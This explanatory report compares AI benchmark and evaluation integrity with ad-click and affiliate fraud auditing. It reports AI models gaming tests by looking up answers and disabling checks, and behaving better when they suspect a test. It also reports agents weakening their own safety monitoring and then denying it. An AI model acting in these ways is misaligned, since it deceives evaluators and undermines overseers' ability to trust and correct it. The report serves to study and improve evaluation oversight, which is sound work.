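If the model solves 410 of the 500 problems, it scores 82%. If the developer decides that 20 of the 90 failures were technical faults and leaves them out, the score becomes 410/480, or 85.4%. Leaving them out is fair if the server crashed by itself, but not if the model's code crashed it. Someone who sees only the published percentage can't tell which happened.

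| Record | Who usually writes it | Who gains from a flattering choice or error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and correct answers | Benchmark's owner, or the developer for internal tests | Developer whose model has already seen them |
| Name of the model version | Developer | Developer, if the tested version is better than the one on sale |
| Test setup | Whoever runs the test, sometimes with the developer's settings | Developer whose model the setup suits |
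| Transcript | Software of whoever runs the test, with contents from the model | Developer, if bad runs go missing |
| Score for each attempt | Scoring program, human marker or another AI model | Developer, from lenient marking |
| List of exclusions | Whoever runs the test | Developer, if failures drop out |
| Published figure | Developer or a public leaderboard | Developer; leaderboard, from the attention |

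An outside evaluator, a body other than the developer that tests or audits an AI system, can take over several of these rows, but it still depends on the developer for the model.

Exclusions occur in real comparisons too. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that Muse Spark, a model released in 2026, scored 65.4% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Anthropic had reported 93.0% for its model Claude Opus 4.6, but had counted only 37 of the 40 challenges. If Claude had failed the other three, its score would have been 86.0%, so the exclusion explains at most 7 of the 28 points between the two models. Readers can calculate this only because both the number of challenges counted and the score are public.

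### The best of ten equal variants

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Outsiders cast the votes and the Arena keeps the log, so a developer seems to have little influence over the result.

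Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. There was also no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

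It is easy to work out why this inflates scores. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and each measured score differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a variant chosen in advance, the error averages zero. For the variant with the highest score it doesn't, because the developer has in effect picked the luckiest error. If there are *n* independent errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest one averages

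σ × *c*ₙ, where *c*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*.

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under it to the left of *x*. For ten variants, *c*ₙ is about 1.54, so the published score is on average 7.7 points too high.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess, noise of 5 points | Average excess, noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
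| 27 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the Arena. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points. Two identical models would then differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

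Picking the best variant is reasonable if the variants really differ. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and the test noise has a standard deviation of 5. The winner of ten will score about 17 points above the average variant, and about 14 of those points will be real. If the developer publishes that score, it overstates the model's quality by 3 or 4 points. It could avoid this by testing the winner again and publishing only the second result.

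Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the private variants. Their simulations don't settle the amount either, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Eight of the 13 authors disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena. But other developers could repeat the experiment with identical models, so readers don't have to take its result on trust.

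### Early access to the questions

The Arena also gave some developers more data they could train on than others. Each vote comes with a request from a real user, and a developer that serves its own model receives every request the model answers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download together received 29.7%.

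"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which versions of a model were trained with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore climb the leaderboard without improving its model much for other purposes. The developer wouldn't have to cheat to do this, and people who use chatbots the way Arena visitors do might prefer the resulting model.

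The best-known dispute over access to test questions concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with money from OpenAI. OpenAI received many of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The two had an oral agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI's access doesn't mean it broke the agreement, but outsiders had to take its word that it hadn't.

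Models have since become so strong that the old scores matter little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a 2026 model, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. It also reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems, which had no answer key that anyone could have seen early.

### One model, two accurate scores

The test setup can change a score more than any of these practices can. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which owns the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's model.

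On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. Without these features, the model presumably has to redo some of its earlier reasoning. At "low" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

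Both figures can be accurate because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The adapted one measures how well a model plays when it uses the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer using those features will get. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize chose a generic setup to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses more visible, whereas commercial developers tune theirs to each model's quirks.

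It would be a mistake to compare one company's adapted score with another's standard score and credit the whole difference to the model. OpenAI's announcement makes this mistake easy because its opening gives the 99.9% without naming the setup. ARC Prize published both the adapted and standard scores the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize now reports both on its leaderboard with labels.

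ARC Prize ran these tests itself, but it notes that it can't see the hidden reasoning that the adapted setup preserves, so its records are incomplete. An outside evaluator can thus have a record of every move a model made in a game and still lack some of the reasoning behind those moves.

### Solved, but by the wrong route

A score can also be wrong because the model found a way around the task. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search the center's own past transcripts for cheating. (This is a different Benjamin Edelman from the affiliate-fraud investigator.) They count a solution as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the test checks, even if the model broke no stated rule and couldn't have known better.

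| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking challenges | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version, security flaws | Crashed the server by a generic attack instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

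These shares are small, but they include only cheating that succeeded and that the reviewers found. They are also shares of all transcripts, including those of failed attempts. If the models solved a hypothetical 40% of the CVE-Bench tasks, 4.8% of transcripts would be 12% of the successes.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST recounts that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the website hosting many of the benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated in most cases. Newer models do better on this test. Meta reports cheating rates of 0% for Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the test was public by then,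 and in 12 of 100 attempts Muse Spark's reasoning showed suspicion that it was being tested.

CAISI kept its own log and gained nothing from scores that models obtained by cheating. The log was accurate, as click logs were in cookie stuffing. But a transcript, unlike a click log, shows how the model reached its solution, so a reviewer can reject individual solutions that relied on cheating. CAISI (2025) therefore urges other evaluators to use transcript-analysis tools and share what they find. Outsiders can't check transcripts if a developer publishes only the score.

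### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It raises the concern that good behavior in a test may not predict behavior elsewhere, as Honey's tester detection illustrated.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a higher rate of evaluation awareness (recognition that a scenario is a test) in Muse Spark than in any other model it had seen. The model's written reasoning often labeled scenarios "alignment tests" (tests of whether an AI behaves as its makers intend), named organizations such as Apollo, and gave the test as a reason for behaving well. Meta then used an AI classifier to read Muse Spark's reasoning in Meta's own alignment evaluations. On average, the classifier found some suspicion of being tested in 10.9% of samples, explicit recognition in 3.9% and certainty in 0.7%.

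The rate of suspicion was 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal ones that nobody had discussed publicly. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included discussion of the public tests, or that the internal scenarios looked more realistic. Either way, public tests are the easiest for outsiders to check but may also be the easiest for a model to recognize.

Meta compared samples in which the model's output expressed suspicion with samples in which it didn't. The difference was statistically significant in three evaluations, and in all three the samples that expressed suspicion looked better.

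| Evaluation | What it measures | With suspicion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declining to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Inventing the contents of an absent image | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Obeying the right instruction when several conflict | 87% | 82% |

The effect on the overall scores was small. On AbstentionBench the model voiced suspicion in 100 of 1,178 samples, so a difference of 25 points within those samples adds only about 2 points to the total. Suspicion may not have caused the difference. An obviously artificial question could be easy both to recognize as a test and to answer correctly, and Meta warns that such confounders are plausible. But a model may also suspect a test without writing it down, and the classifier would miss that.

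Meta's summary reports that awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. The detailed analysis reports 3 of 10, and its table has nine rows. The total of 20 seems to include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness. Both figures may be defensible, but 15% sounds milder than 30%, and the developer chose which to put in the summary.

Meta found no evidence of awareness in the dangerous-capability tests that informed its decision to release Muse Spark. It concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone can't rule this out. An outsider could read Honey's conditions in its code and settings file. Nobody wrote such conditions for Muse Spark, so the closest thing to inspect is the model's written reasoning. Meta has that reasoning for its own model but not for its competitors' models, so it couldn't say whether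 theirs were any better.

It counts in Meta's favor that it published Apollo's finding at all.

### How far the comparison with advertising holds

Parts of the comparison are weak. An advertiser can't rerun past clicks, but anyone with the money can retest a public model, and rivals have good reason to. Meta ran several competitors' models for its report. After inspecting the transcripts of one test, based on past machine-learning competitions, it noted that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions. An affiliate's competitors could rarely examine its traffic as closely.

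Retesting can be expensive. ARC Prize's two headline runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and $19,000. Outsiders also can't retest a private variant, such as one of Meta's 27, or a model that a developer uses only internally. A new test can show that a published score was too high, but not how many versions the developer tried first or what the developer knew when it published.

Developers are also few and well known. Singh and colleagues counted 42 companies and laboratories on the Arena, while Snyder and Kanich saw thousands of Amazon affiliates, and a single person could hold several accounts. A large developer that falsified a result could hardly come back under another name, so it has much more to lose than a typical cookie stuffer. But size also protects large developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8% of the Arena's data, and a leaderboard without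 their models would interest hardly anyone. Rakuten had a similar problem with Honey and readmitted it within months.

Payment also works differently, except under per-resolution pricing. A stuffed cookie could earn a commission by itself, so repeating the trick millions of times was profitable, whereas an extra point on a benchmark is rewarded only later, through sales, investment and reputation. This indirect reward probably reduces petty fraud, but it makes the one figure in the launch announcement very valuable. It also makes harm difficult to prove. eBay could at least add up the commissions it had paid, but a business that bought access to a model because of an inflated score would have to show that the score changed its decision and what the decision cost.

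The most important difference may be that nobody in these AI cases is known to have invented a record, whereas Uber accused Phunware of making up the names of the apps where Uber's ads ran. The Arena's votes were real, ARC Prize ran both of its tests, and CAISI's models produced the solutions that the scoring programs accepted. The problems came from which results were published and how people interpreted them. Proving that every published transcript is genuine would therefore miss most of the known AI problems. A complete list of attempts, including unpublished ones, would catch more of them.

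An AI agent that works on its developer's computers may be able to reach the systems that monitor it, a problem affiliate marketing doesn't have because a click can't change the log that records it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

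## Independent logging: what a third party's record can prove

Buyers who distrust a seller's log can have a third party keep one, but the third party may still depend on the seller for its data. TUNE, which tracked installs for Uber, recorded whatever app names the ad networks sent it, and Uber says some of those names were false.

### Facebook's missing three seconds

In September 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated how long people watched videos on its site, because its average left out everyone who stopped within three seconds. Bailey (2016) reported in *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error* that the mistake had not changed what Facebook charged. But analysts thought advertising agencies might have used the figure to divide their budgets between Facebook and its competitors.

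Suppose 100 people start a video, and 45 leave after one second while the other 55 watch for ten. The true average is 5.95 seconds. Leaving out the 45 raises it to 10 seconds, which is 68% too high and within the 60% to 80% range that Facebook gave an ad-buying agency. Facebook could have timed every view correctly and still published this average. An advertiser could have found the mistake from the individual times, but not from the average alone.

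Some small advertisers sued. After reading about 80,000 pages of Facebook's internal records, they alleged that the company had known about the problem since January 2015 and that the real overstatement was 150% to 900% (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*). In the example above, an overstatement of 150% would mean that two-thirds of viewers left after a second. Facebook denied hiding the error. In 2019 it agreed to pay $40 million while calling the suit "without merit" (Fortune, 2019), so no trial settled which range was right.

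The admission added to the pressure for outside measurement. Procter & Gamble's chief brand officer threatened to stop buying digital advertising from companies that did not adopt the standards of the Media Rating Council (MRC), the body that accredits Google's click counts. In early 2017 Facebook agreed to an MRC audit. It also promised outside measurement firms more detailed data, such as how many milliseconds each ad was on screen, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Slowly Embraces MRC, Agrees To Independent Audit*.

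Outside firms with that kind of data for videos would probably have caught the 2016 mistake, because the fault was in Facebook's formula. They could not have caught a false viewing time in the data itself. The MRC recognizes this difference. Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council* reproduces an email in which an MRC executive discusses firms that had begun receiving data about video ads on Google's partner sites. The MRC's accreditation letters call these firms' work "independent third-party calculation and reporting", and the MRC does not consider it "direct independent measurement".

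### What accreditation covers

The MRC dates from 1963, when Congress was investigating the accuracy of broadcast ratings. An accounting firm examines how a company collects its data, filters out invalid activity and reports the results; the MRC does no measuring itself. MediaPost's *Measurement Quality Through Accreditation* describes the steps. A first-time applicant goes through a preliminary review and fixes any gaps found. The accountants then test the applicant's controls and data against published standards, and the applicant can respond to their draft report. A committee of MRC members, many of whom may be the applicant's clients, then votes on accreditation. The process repeats every year.

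About 110 products had accreditation in mid-2026, according to PPC Land. Each accreditation covers a particular measurement in a particular setting, not a whole company. Meta gained accreditation in June 2025 for its brand-safety controls, which are meant to keep advertisements away from unsuitable posts. MediaPost's *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds* reports that Meta withdrew from the yearly brand-safety audits that September and lost the accreditation. But it kept its accreditation for counting ad displays and detecting invalid traffic, according to EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits*.

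Independent measurers also make mistakes. In 2021, the Media Rating Council found that Nielsen, which measures television audiences for broadcasters and advertisers, had underreported viewing among adults aged 18 to 49 by 2% to 6%. A trade group estimated that a single ratings point of undercounting was worth about $39 million in revenue. In March 2025, Adalytics, a firm that investigates online advertising, reported that advertisements were still reaching bots on the industry's published lists, even though the brands had hired verification firms. One of those firms, DoubleVerify, called the findings "inaccurate and misleading" in its *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*.

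### Clicks that Google never billed

In August 2006, soon after the judge approved the Lane's Gifts settlement, Google published a paper attacking Click Forensics, ClickFacts and AdWatcher, three companies that audited clicks for advertisers. It accused them of reporting "fictitious clicks", events that Google had never recorded as ad clicks or charged for. According to Google, one auditor called 1,278 clicks fraudulent when only 850 clicks appeared in Google's log. If the log was complete, at least a third of the clicks the auditor called fraudulent were not clicks on Google's ads.

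MediaPost's *Google Lashes Out At Click-Fraud Auditors* gives more of Google's examples. ClickFacts listed 54 clicks from one internet address within 26 seconds, but Google had billed the advertiser for only one 57-cent click from that address all month. AdWatcher reported about 12,000 invalid clicks on an account in June, twice the total number of clicks Google had charged for.

The auditors could not see clicks on an advertisement, so they counted visits to the page it led to. A visitor who looked around the advertiser's site and then pressed the back button might load that page again, and the auditor would count another ad click. One firm also confused clicks on Yahoo's advertisements with clicks on Google's because of its cookies.

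Google's other evidence was that the clicks flagged as fraudulent often led to sales. In one case, 5.1% of them converted, compared with 5.8% of all the advertiser's clicks. If fraudulent clicks never convert and genuine ones convert at 5.8%, only about 12% of the clicks the auditor flagged were fraudulent (1 − 5.1/5.8). This estimate is rough because some fraudsters may fake conversions, but it suggests that the auditor mostly flagged ordinary customers.

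Google had an interest in these findings because it was defending its bills. It also chose the examples and checked them against a log that outsiders could not inspect. Battelle Media blamed Google's trouble with advertisers on the company's refusal to explain why it considered their concerns invalid. The auditors had an interest too, since a high estimate of click fraud gave advertisers a reason to hire them.

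ClickFacts conceded that it had counted fictitious clicks in February and said it had since corrected its method. When Google produced a similar example from June, ClickFacts answered that the June report was only a summary and did not separate paid clicks from unpaid ones. AdWatcher did not reply to MediaPost.

Click Forensics' chief executive, Tom Cuthbert, defended the company's work, saying Google had apparently analyzed data from just one of its 2,000 customers, according to Adweek's *Google: Click Fraud Estimates ‘Invalid’*. He told ClickZ, in *Google Calls Click Fraud Much Ado About Nothing*, that Google was looking at "one pebble on a sea shore". Data from one customer can't establish the error rate for all 2,000, but visitors reload pages on every website, so the same counting method would have inflated other customers' figures too.

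Cuthbert's stronger objection was that search companies were "the final arbiter" of which clicks advertisers paid for. Even an auditor with a perfect count could only take its findings to Google.

### One click, several page loads

Since 2005, Google had offered a technical remedy called auto-tagging, which adds a unique code to the landing page's address each time someone clicks an advertisement. In *Better click tracking with Auto-tagging*, Cutts, who worked at Google but not on advertising, describes a visitor who clicks an advertisement, reloads the page, moves to another page and then presses the back button. The advertiser's log may show three visits to the first page, but all three carry the same code, so an auditor who counts different codes finds one click.

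Google charges at most once for each code, so the two logs can be compared. If an advertiser's log contains 900 different codes, a bill for 880 clicks is consistent with it, since Google may have filtered out the other 20, but a bill for 950 would include at least 50 charges that need explaining.

The cause of a discrepancy may still be hard to find. One reader commented on Cutts's post that Google had charged for 15 clicks in January, but the server's log held only nine codes. Google may have overcharged, or the log may have missed some visitors. Another reader found addresses with old codes in Google's unpaid search results, so even a visit with a code was not always an ad click. Because Google won't identify the clicks it billed, the advertiser can compare only totals.

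An AI evaluator could borrow the idea by issuing a number for each test run before it starts. If run 37 is missing from the published results, readers can ask what happened to it. This scheme is an inference from advertising, and it works only if the developer cannot run the same test without a number. Otherwise the developer could try ten variants in private and register only the best one.

### Three ways to test another company's model

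The simplest arrangement for an outside evaluator is to test a model that is already on sale. The evaluator writes the questions, saves the answers and calculates the score, so the developer can't drop a bad run afterwards. But the questions still pass through the developer's servers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with a school exam, where students can take away only what they remember. An AI service receives the full text of every question and can store it for later training.

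A dishonest provider could go further by recognizing likely test questions and sending them to a better model than ordinary customers get. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark evasion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, where they describe it as a possible attack and do not accuse any company of it. It would work much like Honey's software, which followed the rules only for suspected testers.

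If the model is unreleased, the evaluator usually has to test it on the developer's servers. The developer chooses the version, provides the tools and can watch the test as it happens. It may also withhold some records, such as the model's hidden reasoning. The evaluator can save all the answers it receives but may be unable to check which model wrote them. After the test, the developer can release a different version.

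The developer has the least influence when the evaluator runs the model itself and holds its own questions, transcripts and scores. NIST comes close to this when it tests face-recognition software. Truong and colleagues explain that NIST hides the test images from the companies, often even after the test, and gives every company the same data and environment. A developer tested this way could still submit a version tuned to do well on the test, or later sell a different version.

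| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the developer can still alter |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider tests the public model | Questions and answers | Which model answers, during or after the test |
| Outsider tests an unreleased model on the developer's servers | Questions, answers and the progress of the test | Model version, tools, and any records the outsider does not copy |
| Outsider runs the model and holds its own questions, transcripts and scores | What the outsider reports | Version submitted, and version later sold |

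Readers can't judge a test if evaluators keep everything about it secret. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They also warn that companies with private tests often sell access or advice to the developers they rank, so an outsider may not be neutral.

### A log that reveals later changes

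An evaluator that holds the transcripts could change them later, and so could a developer that holds its own. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing a single letter gives a completely different hash, and the function's designers try to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same one. The log works as follows:

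1. The keeper of the log calculates a hash from the first entry.
2. For each later entry, the keeper combines the new entry with the previous hash and calculates a hash from the two together. If *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* the hash function, the new hash is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).
3. From time to time, the keeper publishes the latest hash or deposits it with somebody else.
4. An auditor later recalculates the chain from the entries and compares the result with the deposited hash.

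A toy rule shows why this works. It starts with a hash of zero. For each new score, it multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the score and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone later raises the second score from 61 to 71.

| Run | Original score | Original hash | Altered score | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 082 | 82 | 082 |
| 2 | 61 | 095 | 71 | 105 |
| 3 | 90 | 605 | 90 | 975 |

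The third score is the same in both versions, but its hash has changed because it depends on the second hash. If the auditor holds the number 605, the altered log fails the check. Removing a run would normally change the last hash too. Real systems use much longer hashes, and their functions are far harder to cheat.

Without the deposit in step 3, the log proves very little. A developer that keeps both the entries and the hashes can change a score, recalculate the hashes that follow and present a chain with no visible fault. It can do the same with any entries written since the last deposit.

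Even a perfect chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit. It does not show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that every test run got an entry. A hash also cannot restore a lost file, so an outsider that wants the evidence to survive needs a full copy. If Phunware had deposited hashes of its placement logs, Uber might have proved that those logs once existed but still could not have read them.

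### Which model answered?

The model name in a log may be false, and the best evidence of this concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. It identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

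The team then bought access to models from three of the services and compared them with the official versions. Of the 24 models offered, 11 failed an identity test and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues did not warn the services, in case the services changed their behavior. A failed identity test makes a swapped model likely but does not prove it. The study also did not test whether developers misname their own models.

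Auditors can recognize many models by their writing style. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which software told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller versions of the same model about 80% of the time. When they tried the approach on compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely and so cost less to run, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. Another of their tests, which compares large samples of answers, could not detect a provider that sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed version.

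Word-by-word probabilities from the model give stronger evidence, but the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to compare them against, and many providers don't supply them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only what ordinary users see and have no control over internal logging.

Identity tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that several of them compare a service with the claimed model under one set of settings. If the provider changes those settings, it may appear to have swapped the model. The click auditors similarly mistook a reloaded page for a new click.

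### What it costs to prove a model's identity

One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that the computer's owner cannot look into or change. The chip can sign a statement of which program and model are running inside it. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this the most powerful tool for creating verifiable records of AI agents. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. Sealing the chip reduced the number of words processed per second by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time, and by about 15% with one request at a time.

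*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same technology to AI tests. The evaluator and the developer load the questions, scoring code and model into sealed hardware, which runs the test and signs the result. They publish the result in a register, and users can later check that they are using the model that passed. The prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running the test on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on graphics chips. This is much worse than Cai and colleagues' result, presumably because the prototype did not use graphics chips.

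Sealed hardware requires users to trust the company that made the chip, but a cryptographic proof does not. The provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model. With each answer, the provider supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

These proofs are hard to use because they require so much computing. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model, assuming a separate proof for each token (word piece). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM on a single pass over a text. Proving took 34 to 48 seconds, or 249 to 341 times as long as running the model without a proof.

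Newer systems are cheaper but usually give something up:

| System | Reported result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| *Sable* (2026) | 40 to 64 times less proving time than zkLLM, after adjusting for model size and text length | Does not hide the model; part of the gain comes from newer hardware |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run, against 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof | Proof is larger and includes some of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training |
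| Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next* | 450 seconds of proving on a graphics chip, for a very small model | Checks only a sample of the computation |

Song's approach is the most relevant to commercial services because the provider can run its model as usual and construct the proof afterwards. The proof covers randomly chosen parts of the computation. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is

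(1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is wrong, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheat might keep generating proofs until one passed, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Even then, the chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

But under these default settings, a provider could substitute just under half the words in every answer and still pass. Song thinks this is acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole answer, affect much more than half the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the words would take 2,073 checks instead of 315, and producing the proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. The 450-second test used only 153 checks and a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

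The commitment could also do for AI tests what Google's click codes do for advertising. If an evaluator's report included the commitment of the model it tested, a customer could check that later answers came from the same model. Song does not propose this use, but it follows from the design. The check would not rule out that the model might behave differently when it detected signs of a test.

### Secrecy, security and skill

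Developers can reasonably object that outside testing exposes trade secrets. Song lists things a provider may want to hide, including the model's weights, its size and the instructions it receives before a user's question. Evaluators have secrets too, since a test is much less useful once the developer has the questions. Sealed hardware could protect both sides, because neither needs to show its files to the other. Cryptographic proofs are also meant to protect the developer, but Song says that secrecy has not yet been fully demonstrated for the fastest version of the system.

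Giving an evaluator a model's weights also creates another copy that thieves could steal. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the model in sealed hardware in its own building and letting only questions, answers and signed results in and out. But Song warns that such hardware is only as secure as the chip maker's keys and software, and that attackers may be able to extract secrets from it indirectly. Many tests do not require a copy of the weights. An evaluator can use the public service and keep its own transcripts, if it accepts that the developer will see the questions.

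Outsiders may be worse at testing, and this is the hardest objection to dismiss. A developer knows which tools and settings suit its model, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much those can matter. An independent company can also make an elementary counting error and charge customers for the result, as the click auditors of 2006 did.

The MRC lets a company under audit respond to the accountants' draft before the committee votes. As a similar compromise, an AI developer could see the disputed transcripts, explain a crash or a bad setting, and ask for another run, while the evaluator kept the originals and published both results. This would give developers a chance to correct mistakes without controlling the log. In 2006 only Google had that chance, because it could check the auditors' reports against its own log and they had no way to check that log.

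## Matching reported sales against the advertiser's own records

The click auditors of 2006 had to infer what Google was billing because only Google held the click log. But an advertiser that pays per sale has its own records of orders and payments, so it can check a network's list of sales against them before it pays.

### From 1,000 reported sales to 790

The usual name for this check is reconciliation. For each conversion, the network's list gives an order number, a date, an amount and the affiliate who gets the credit. The advertiser's order database has the same order numbers, so a program can join the two lists. The work goes roughly like this:

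1. Look up each reported order number in the database. Decline the sale if there is no such order, and correct the amount if it is wrong.
2. If an order number appears twice, keep one entry. A shopper who reloads the confirmation page may cause a duplicate.
3. Decline orders that the customer cancelled, returned in full or never paid for.
4. Query whatever still looks wrong, such as a voucher code that the affiliate had no permission to use, and release payment for the rest.

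Suppose a network reports 1,000 sales of $100 each at a 5% commission. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Sales removed | Sales left | Commission left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's list | – | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Order number reported twice | 25 | 975 | $4,875 |
| No such order | 15 | 960 | $4,800 |
| Cancelled | 50 | 910 | $4,550 |
| Returned in full | 90 | 820 | $4,100 |
| Payment failed | 10 | 810 | $4,050 |
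| Queried, then declined | 20 | 790 | $3,950 |

If customers returned an average of $25 worth of goods from each of another 40 orders, keeping the rest, the commission falls by a further $50. The advertiser pays $3,900 instead of $5,000.

The advertiser has limited time to check each sale. According to Awin's *Understanding commission validation*, each sale stays pending for a set period, and the network then automatically approves anything the advertiser hasn't reviewed. Advertisers can't turn this off. Awin recommends a period equal to the time allowed for returns plus seven days. Once the affiliate has the money, the network can't take it back. But Pepperjam, another network, lets advertisers correct orders from months they have already settled, and the adjustment appears on a later invoice, according to Pepperjam's *Corrections*.

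The deadline matters most in businesses such as travel, where customers book long in advance. Amarasekara and Mathrani describe an affiliate who books a car himself for a date months away, collects the commission and then cancels. The car-rental company they studied caught this with a program that matched the network's list against its own bookings. But matching reveals the fraud only after the cancellation, so an advertiser that pays commission after 30 days for a car due in six months will find nothing wrong when it pays.

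Some shops have automated the matching. Awin's *Shopify auto-validation* describes an app that passes cancellations and refunds from a shop's order system to the network, which declines or reduces the commission. The network approves every other sale at the end of the returns period.

Reconciliation protects the advertiser better than the affiliate. The advertiser owns the order database and saves money whenever it declines a sale. Awin asks the advertiser for a clear reason, but an affiliate who is told that a customer returned the goods can't look up the order. Some of the permitted reasons also deny commission to affiliates who did their part, such as when the product is out of stock and there is no alternative.

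### A real order with the wrong affiliate

Suppose 300 of the 790 payable sales were credited to affiliates through stuffed cookies. Each sale would still have an order number, a payment and a customer who kept the goods, so the table would not change. Matching shows whether a sale happened, but not who caused it or whether it would have happened anyway.

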